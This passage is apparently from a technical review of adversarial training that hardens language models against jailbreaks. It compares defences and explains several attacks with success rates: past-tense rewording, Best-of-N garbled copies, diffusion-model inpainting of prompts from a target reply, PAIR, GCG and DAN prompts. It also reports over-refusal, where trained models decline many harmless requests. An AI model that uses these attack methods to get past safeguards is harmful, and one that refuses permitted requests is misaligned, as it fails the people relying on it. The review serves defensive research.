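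Sheshadri and colleagues reported much smaller side effects on Llama 3. Their model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and its MT-Bench score by about 1%. They penalised the model when its predictions on ordinary conversations departed from the original model's, instead of training it on the conversations themselves. They found that this generally preserved performance better, which may partly explain the smaller side effects.

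Both refusals and poor answers affect Fu and Wang's win rates, which fell on every model. In the most extreme case, Mistral, CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 56% to 12% but also cut the win rate from 91% to 16%. Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to an earlier version of Mistral. Their model answered all 40 harmless commands, but PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of behaviours. Fu and Wang didn't count refusals separately, so some of their Mistral model's apparent robustness to PAIR may come from a general decline in its ability or willingness to answer.

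## Widening the training prompts: MixAT and Distributional Adversarial Training

CAT and latent training search thoroughly for attacks in a small region around each harmful request in the training data, but a reworded request can fall outside that region. MixAT and Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) add reworded requests to the training data and run the embedding attack on those as well.

### A change of tense

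Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that an attacker needs little rewording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about the past, so that a request for a pancake recipe might become "How did people make pancakes?" With 20 tries per request and GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 23% to 98% on R2D2 and from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, where a single try worked for 57% of requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rates were lower, at 56% for R2D2 and 65% for GPT-4o. Questions about the future worked nearly as well on R2D2 (94%), but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet they worked for only 5% of requests, compared with 53% for the past tense.

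Developers can close this gap if they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense questions, then tested it on different harmful requests. When the refusals made up 2% of the training data, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%.

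Hu and colleagues give translation into languages with little text online as another example of such a gap, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work in which refusal training tended to carry over to other languages. Either way, developers can't list every rewording in advance, so they need a way to generate them.

### MixAT: embedding attacks on rewritten requests

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, took their rewrites from PAP, the attack that adds persuasive arguments to a request. PAP has 40 persuasion strategies and needs little computation, because it doesn't search for the best rewrite. MixAT then runs CAT's embedding attack on the result, so the allowed set becomes

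$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,E(x')+\delta\ :\ x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of rewrites of the request $x$, and $E$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ mean the same as in CAT.

A rewrite of the pancake request might add that the recipe is for a school fundraiser. By default, MixAT uses a rewrite half of the time and the plain request the other half. Some models became worse at refusing plain requests when training included too few of them.

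The team also built DualAT, a variant that uses the same two methods without combining them. It trains on either an unperturbed rewrite or an embedding attack against the plain request.

### Counting a behaviour as broken if any attack works

Different attacks often succeed on different behaviours, and a real attacker can try several. Dékány and colleagues therefore report an "at least one" attack success rate:

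$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a}\, s_{i,a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of behaviours, and $s_{i,a}$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on behaviour $i$ and 0 otherwise. On a CAT-trained Zephyr model, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of behaviours, but for 70% of behaviours at least one attack succeeded.

This worst-case rate cannot fall as testers add attacks, so two rates are comparable only if they cover the same attacks. A judge's false alarms also accumulate, because wrongly judging a single attack successful is enough to mark the behaviour as broken.

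The table shows results for Zephyr 7B on 40 HarmBench behaviours. The worst case covers seven attacks, including the plain request. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal over-refusal.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Worst case | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
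| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| PAP rewrites only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on rewrites alone protected the model against PAP and largely against PAIR, whose prompts are also prose, but GCG and human jailbreaks still worked on more than half of the behaviours. CAT protected better against GCG and human jailbreaks and worse against PAP and PAIR. Training on both rewrites and embedding attacks removed most of these weaknesses, and running the embedding attack on top of the rewrites worked somewhat better than alternating between the two.

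MixAT did not train on PAIR or GCG prompts, so its low attack success rates against them are evidence that robustness transfers. Its PAP result doesn't show transfer, because it trained on PAP prompts.

The improvement varied between models. MixAT's worst-case rate was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 25% on Llama 3 8B, while CAT's was between 82.5% and 92.5% on all three. On Mistral 7B, MixAT still failed on 52.5% of behaviours.

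These rates are noisy. When Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times on the same CAT model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of behaviours, and the worst-case rate varied between 40% and 70%. MixAT's worst-case rate varied only between 12.5% and 17.5%. PAIR's 7.5% on R2D2 is also far below the 48% that Mazeika and colleagues measured, so a single PAIR result is weak evidence of how robust a moderately robust model is. But the gap between CAT and MixAT is too large to be noise. On 240 behaviours, with GCG and the human jailbreaks left out to save time, the worst-case rate was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

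### What MixAT costs

Training Zephyr with MixAT took 4 hours on two A100 processors. CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on the same hardware, mostly because it ran for 760 updates instead of 300. CAT's worst-case rate was 75% when the team stopped it after 300 updates, so the shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training mix increased the training time on one H200 processor from about 2 hours to 16.

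The embedding attack has to run against the current model. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance on the original Llama 3, the trained model's worst-case rate rose from 25% to 52.5%.

The larger drawback is over-refusal. Llama 3 answered 98% of the XSTest requests before training, 40% after MixAT and 48.4% after CAT. Zephyr's share ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

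A developer can also keep the same prompts and change how much each one counts. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called WARDEN. It gives each attacked example a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is the model's loss on the example and $\tau$ is a number the method adjusts during training. With $\tau=1$, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. With $\tau=10$, they get weights of 0.45 and 0.55, close to the equal weights of an ordinary average.

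On Mistral 7B, WARDEN cut the average attack success rate of a CAPO-trained model from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr, it cut MixAT's average from 1.25% to zero. Both averages covered plain requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR or other adaptive rewrites. WARDEN can make a model learn more from its hardest training prompts, but it can't add types of prompt that are missing from the training data.

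### The worst nearby input and the range of possible prompts

DAT's starting point is that adversarial training can fail in two ways. Hu and colleagues write the quantity that a developer would like to minimise as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the distribution of prompts and harmful replies in natural language. A developer can't sample from it directly, so adversarial training replaces the average over $\tilde q$ with an average over a fixed dataset.

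The inner loop may fail to find the worst $\delta$ near a training prompt. This is an optimisation error, and stronger attacks reduce it. The dataset may also lack the kinds of prompt that people write, which is a coverage error. If the only training prompt is "Give me a pancake recipe", even a perfect search around it may never come near "How did people make pancakes in the 1950s?"

Hu and colleagues match these errors with two kinds of prompt. A data-specific prompt is one for which the harmful reply would be a plausible continuation in ordinary text. Language models learn from largely overlapping text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model, as a GCG suffix often does, and should transfer poorly.

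The division is a matter of degree. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG suffixes made for Llama 3 8B worked for 72% of behaviours on Qwen2.5-7B but for none on a Llama 3 model with latent training.

### Best-of-N: many garbled copies

Two more attacks matter for judging DAT, and both depend on many attempts. Best-of-N, from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and swaps characters while keeping the request readable. It sends one garbled copy after another until the model complies.

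With up to 10,000 copies per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with only 0.6% of plain requests sent once. The attack also succeeded 52% of the time against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content. People checked every reply that the automatic judge had flagged. Successful prompts worked again only about 20% of the time when resent, so the attack relies more on variety and luck than on finding a reliable prompt.

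Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly follows

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41% with 100 copies and 78% with 10,000, which gives $b\approx 0.28$. Each tenfold increase in copies therefore cut $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ almost in half. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law, so forecasts for much larger $N$ are uncertain.

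### Inpainting: sampling a prompt from its reply

The inpainting attack of Lüdke and colleagues starts with a given reply and uses a diffusion language model to fill in a prompt that would lead to it. The model can do this because it learns to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and so learns which prompts and replies occur together. An ordinary language model predicts what follows a prompt, so it can't easily produce a prompt for a given reply.

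1. Fix the reply, such as "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and put a row of hidden tokens in front of it.
2. Let the diffusion model predict all the hidden tokens, using the reply as context.
3. Keep the predictions it is most confident about and hide the others again. The reply stays as it was.
4. Repeat until the whole prompt is visible.

In terms of probability, this approximates sampling from

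$$p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{diff}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{diff}}(y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the fixed reply. The attack doesn't need the target model until it tests the finished prompts. It relies on many tries, so a generator whose prompts work only once in a thousand times would still break a behaviour about 86% of the time with 2,000 prompts.

Lüdke and colleagues tested the attack on three versions of Llama 3 8B with released defences. They also tried 2,000 paraphrases of each request, written by a version of Llama 3 without safety training, to see how much of the attack's success came from the number of tries.

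| Attack | Latent training | Circuit breakers | MixAT with GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PAIR | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| 2,000 paraphrases | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting, 2,000 prompts | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Simple paraphrases beat PAIR on all three models, probably largely because PAIR made only 20 attempts per behaviour. Inpainting did much better than paraphrasing with the same number of prompts, so working backwards from the reply helps. The prompts also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 for 53% of behaviours with 100 tries each, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG suffixes from Llama 3.

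These rates depend a lot on the judge. When the team replaced StrongREJECT, their usual judge, with HarmBench's classifier, inpainting's rate on the MixAT model dropped from 88% to 45%. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) found in a human study of several recent attacks that automatic judges overestimated success rates by up to 213%, giving rates up to about three times those that people found.

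### The DAT objective

DAT uses inpainting to produce training prompts and CAT to attack them. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\Big(\underbrace{\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\ \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

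The average is over harmful replies $y$ from a dataset and prompts $x$ that the diffusion model samples for each reply. The maximum is CAT's inner loop, and the away and toward losses also come from CAT. Like the penalty Sheshadri and colleagues used, the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

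Hu and colleagues took 100 behaviours from HarmBench's training set and sampled 1,000 prompts for each with LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion language model. They tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect, had a judge score the replies, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts, which stayed fixed while the embedding attack adapted to the model during training.

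They also removed CAT's cut-offs on the losses and its limit on the size of the embedding shift, so only the number of attack steps limits the inner loop. They made the same changes to their CAT baseline.

### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues prove that training on diffusion samples comes close to training on the true distribution if the diffusion model is accurate. They measure accuracy with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. Suppose this distance, averaged over harmful replies, is at most $\varepsilon$, and the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Then

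$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average loss with the diffusion model's prompts in place of natural ones.

For example, suppose three prompts can lead to a certain reply, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The diffusion model samples them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. With $M=5$, the two averages can differ by at most 1. They differ by exactly that much if the loss is $-5$ on the first prompt, which the diffusion model samples too often, and $+5$ on the third, which it samples too rarely.

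The bound offers limited assurance of security. It concerns an average over natural text, and the rare successful prompts that attackers look for hardly affect that average. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for LLaDA. The bound also describes the diffusion model's full distribution, whereas DAT trains on only 16 selected prompts per behaviour, which introduces a finite-sample gap. The proof requires a bounded loss, and clipping is the suggested way to ensure this, but the experiments removed CAT's cut-offs.

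### Results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

The table gives the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B over the 100 behaviours of another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Plain requests and Best-of-N had 1,000 tries each, and inpainting had 1,024. The worst case covers all five attacks. The row "Sampled prompts only" shows a version of DAT without the embedding attack.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain requests | Inpainting | Worst case | XSTest compliance |
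|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 0.672 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Sampled prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

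DAT had by far the lowest worst-case rate. On Qwen2.5-14B, its rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. Dékány and colleagues had measured a worst-case rate of 15% for the same version of MixAT on Llama 3. The increase from 15% to 77% comes mainly from inpainting, which they did not test.

The version without the embedding attack resisted inpainting even better than DAT, and its prompts gave some protection against GCG and PAIR, but it remained vulnerable to Best-of-N. Adding the embedding attack stopped Best-of-N completely and more than halved GCG's success rate.

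### Which results measure robustness transfer

DAT trains on inpainting prompts, so the inpainting column doesn't measure robustness to an unfamiliar attack. The test requests came from another benchmark, so the model had to handle new topics, but the same kind of generator produced the prompts. Like GCG's low success rate against R2D2, the result shows that the training worked against the attack it used.

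The other four columns measure transfer. On Llama 3, DAT did better than CAT against PAIR, worse against GCG and plain requests, and the same against Best-of-N. The average over these four attacks was 4.5% for DAT, 4.25% for CAT and 2.5% for MixAT, though GCG is also a familiar attack for the MixAT model.

The worst-case column mostly repeats the inpainting result. Without inpainting, CAT's worst-case rate would be between 13% (its highest single rate) and 17% (the sum of all four). By the same reasoning, DAT's would be between 8% and 18%. DAT's large lead therefore depends on an attack that only DAT had trained on.

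The evidence for transfer is better on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

DAT clearly beat CAT here and roughly matched MixAT. However, DAT's inner loop took 40 steps on this model and CAT's took only 20, which may explain some of DAT's lead over CAT. On Llama 3, DAT and CAT used the same number of steps but different learning rates, batch sizes and penalties for drifting from the original model.

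DAT's success against inpainting still has practical value, because inpainting is a strong attack that needs no access to the target model. If inpainting's prompts represent what people could write, robustness to them should extend to other natural rewordings. Past-tense questions and translations would test this, but Hu and colleagues only use them to motivate DAT and did not test it on either. Limbach and colleagues trained a diffusion model further to write more effective jailbreak prompts, and tested it on CAT, latent training and circuit breakers but not on DAT.

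### Which sampled prompts help

More prompts per behaviour made DAT more robust to inpainting. As the number rose from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in XSTest compliance. (The main results, with the same number of prompts, give 32%.)

The quality of the prompts also mattered. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 samples per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the other. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46% resistance, more than training on the 16 least effective.

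Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must be data-specific, but the comparison shows more directly that they must succeed in eliciting harmful replies. A prompt that fails to do so even on an undefended model leaves training little to correct, whatever its source. To isolate the effect of natural wording, a study would have to train one model on inpainting prompts and another on equally effective prompts from a different source, such as GCG, then test both on an attack that neither had trained on.

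### Over-refusal under DAT

On Llama 3, XSTest compliance fell from 0.660 to 0.464 with both DAT and CAT, so the sampled prompts don't seem to add to the over-refusal that the embedding attack already causes. Training on the sampled prompts alone lowered compliance to 0.536. Dékány and colleagues found that the original model answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests, so the two teams' figures aren't comparable. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores of 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after.

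On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 0.748 to 0.464 with DAT, to 0.544 with CAT and to 0.388 with MixAT. DAT also lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 86.2% to 81.6%, while CAT left it almost unchanged.

Developers can choose a milder setting. Hu and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the weight $\lambda$ on Llama 3. At compliance levels close to the original model's, DAT was still about as robust to inpainting as the earlier methods, although most inpainting attacks succeeded against those methods.

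## Training an attacker model and a defender model together

DAT and MixAT train the defended model on prompts from fixed generators. A developer can also train the generator. In this version, a second language model, the attacker, rewrites requests to get past the defended model, the defender. The attacker receives a reward when the defender complies, and the defender trains on the attacker's prompts, so earlier attacks should stop working.

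The inner loop then becomes a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every prompt the attacker might write. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by sampling prompts, scoring the results and making the higher-scoring prompts more likely. Unlike GCG, which starts over for each request, an attacker model keeps what it learned from earlier requests in its weights.

### The game and its equilibrium

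Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses:

$$\min_{\rho}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The attacker $\rho$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender $\pi$ writes a reply $y$, and a reward model gives the defender a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The training objective averages over the prompts the attacker writes, whereas the min-max objective for classifiers uses the worst perturbation of each input.

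At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that if a refusal always scores zero, a defender at equilibrium is safe on every prompt. The defender could score zero by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must score at least zero. If some prompt gave it a negative average score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two models would not be at equilibrium.

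Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that this result covers only the average reply to each prompt. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, a defender could score +1 nine times in ten and −1 once, for an average of 0.8. Their version of the game requires the defender's policy to be optimal for every possible prompt (a subgame-perfect equilibrium). Such a defender never gives a reply that scores below zero, provided that a refusal scores at least zero.

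Both proofs describe the end point of training, but neither shows how close real training gets to it. "Safe" means only that the reward model's score is not negative.

### One model in both roles, or two models

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model with separate instructions for attack and defence. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a request from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and rewrites it as the attacker. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
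2. The same model replies as the defender. Each role reasons in writing first, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
3. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender earns points for a harmless reply, and for refusing harmful prompts but not harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite score, plus a bonus for keeping the original intent.

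The team trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. Training the attacker and defender roles pushes their shared weights in opposite directions, and the team found it critical to normalise each role's rewards separately.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because a model that writes harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, developed at Meta and first released in December 2025, trains two separate models. The safety-trained Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so the team used a version without those refusals as the attacker.

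Each model in AdvGame has its own objective:

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{att}}-\beta\log\frac{\rho(x\mid s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)}\Big],\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{def}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the original request, and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models before training. The terms with $\beta$ penalise each model for drifting from its starting point, which also keeps the attacker's prompts readable. The game is zero-sum only if $R_{\text{att}}=-R_{\text{def}}$, a condition AdvGame deliberately avoids.

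### Why the attacker's reward matters

Suppose again that the defender must never give out a pancake recipe. AdvGame trains it to deflect by offering something safe on a related subject, such as the history of pancakes. The table compares two ways of rewarding the attacker, using invented scores.

| Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, negated | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
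| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one prompt gets the recipe 20% of the time and a deflection otherwise, while another gets gibberish 70% of the time and a deflection otherwise. With negated rewards, the attacker's average reward is −0.8 for the first prompt and −0.3 for the second, so it learns to elicit gibberish. With swapped rewards, the averages are 0.2 and 0. On harmless requests, the defender gets its reward for answering, and the attacker gets its reward for eliciting a deflection.

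This objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, which scores harm and refusal separately. If WildGuard labels a gibberish reply as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker still gets a higher reward for gibberish than for a refusal, but it gets the highest reward for a harmful reply.

AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons, because language models judge pairs of replies more reliably than they grade single ones. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt from the defender's side. It then compares these two replies from the attacker's side, which decides which prompt wins. A prompt that changes the meaning of the request can't beat one that keeps it. The defender's loss is

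$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For the winning reply, $h_w$ is the logarithm of its probability under the current defender divided by its probability before training, and $h_l$ is the same quantity for the losing reply. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.63 once the winner is twice as likely as before training and the loser half as likely. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

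Paulus and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows attack success rates on ready-made jailbreaks from three collections, including DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which contains prompts that people shared online.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
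| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current weights write the training text, not a running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

The version of AdvGame that learns from scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it has separate models and swapped rewards. It did clearly better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on HarmBench and DAN. Most of AdvGame's lead on those two benchmarks therefore seems to come from preference learning and weight averaging rather than the new game. The team didn't test negated rewards or shared weights separately.

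### Starting with a capable attacker

An attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. This matters especially for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning method in MAGIC. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and gives each an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that output. If three replies score 1.5 and one scores −1.5, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per prompt gets a mixed result in only 4% of groups of four. At 30%, it gets one in 75% of groups.

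MAGIC therefore begins with supervised training, in which the attacker learns to imitate example rewrites and the reasoning behind them. The harmful examples come from SorryBench, which contains 440 harmful requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, such as role-play, persuasion or translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated reasoning that could lead from each request to its rewrite. Wen and colleagues also added 20,000 rewritten harmless requests.

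Both models then train with reinforcement learning on 30,000 WildJailbreak requests, half of them harmful. They take turns, starting with the defender, and each trains for 15 steps while the other is frozen. Training against a fixed opponent approximates the best responses in the theory. The team planned 300 steps but stopped at 200.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, June 2026) uses a curriculum instead. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. The attacker starts with single messages and can move on to conversations, where it sees each reply before writing its next message. Joint training starts from the single-message attacker and switches between training the attacker and training the defender every 10 steps, for up to 500 steps. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, an older set, and the harmless ones from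 WildJailbreak.

GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge, and scores each attack as

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

where $a$, $c$ and $d$ run from 0 to 10 and measure how well the reply fits the attacker's goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. A reply with scores of 9, 7 and 8 earns 0.675. A refusal earns nothing, because $a$ is zero. The attacker earns a second reward for a coherent prompt that keeps to the goal, and the defender earns one for helpful answers to harmless requests. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of reward separately before combining them, so that one with little variation still counts.

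After training with the curriculum, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker jailbroke GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench behaviours using up to five messages, up from 60% before training. Models whose refusals had been removed by other methods reached at most 55%, so removing refusals isn't enough to make a model a strong attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the curriculum's effect on the defender by removing it in three runs. The average attack success rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak results had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish the effect. The team suggests that a defender facing an untrained attacker wins too easily to learn much. A single comparison of attacker sizes is consistent with this. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.2% after training with a 14-billion-parameter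 attacker and 31.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Success rates before and after training

All four teams trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender. The next table shows attack success rates on ready-made jailbreaks and the share of harmless requests the model answered. WildJailbreak's harmless requests imitate the form of jailbreaks, while XSTest's are plain questions that only sound dangerous.

| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | XSTest answered |
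|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

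Only the changes within a row are reliable. The untrained model's success rate on HarmBench ranges from 18.8% to 36.3%, mainly because the teams used different judges and prompts. All four methods also trained on requests from WildJailbreak, though its test jailbreaks were new.

General ability changed little on this model. AdvGame's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, and AdvGRPO's MMLU score fell from 73.5% to 73.3%. Results were worse on other models. Llama 3.1 trained with AdvGame answered 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%. DAN prompts still worked on it 42.0% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

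Three of the teams also ran attacks directly on their trained models. None of these attacks took part in the training.

| Method | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.5% → 18.5% | not tested | not tested | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| AdvGame | 45.0% → 7.2% | 48.8% → 10.0% | 61.6% → 25.3% | not tested |
| MAGIC | 44.4% → 25.3% | 63.8% → 35.6% | 43.9% → 11.3% | 47.8% → 24.4% |

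Robustness transferred to every attack, though unevenly. AdvGame protects strongly against PAIR and TAP but less well against GCG, the reverse of R2D2. MAGIC appears to do better against GCG than against PAIR, but its GCG test ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of a full search. PAIR was also limited in that study, to three rounds of rewriting, but still succeeded on a quarter of the behaviours.

Attacks spread over a conversation remained effective after joint training. The success rate of X-Teaming, which uses language models to plan and carry out such attacks, fell from 88% to 80% on Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.9% to 85.4% on MAGIC's.

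### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Training is simpler with a frozen attacker, and the evidence that a learning attacker produces a more robust defender is mixed. In AdvGame, letting the attacker learn halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam, which uses self-play, with the same training on fixed prompts, using Qwen2.5-14B. Self-play lowered the attack success rate from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.4% to 6.4% on HarmBench, but left it almost unchanged on DAN.

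MAGIC's results go the other way:

| Version of MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak success | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without the supervised start | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
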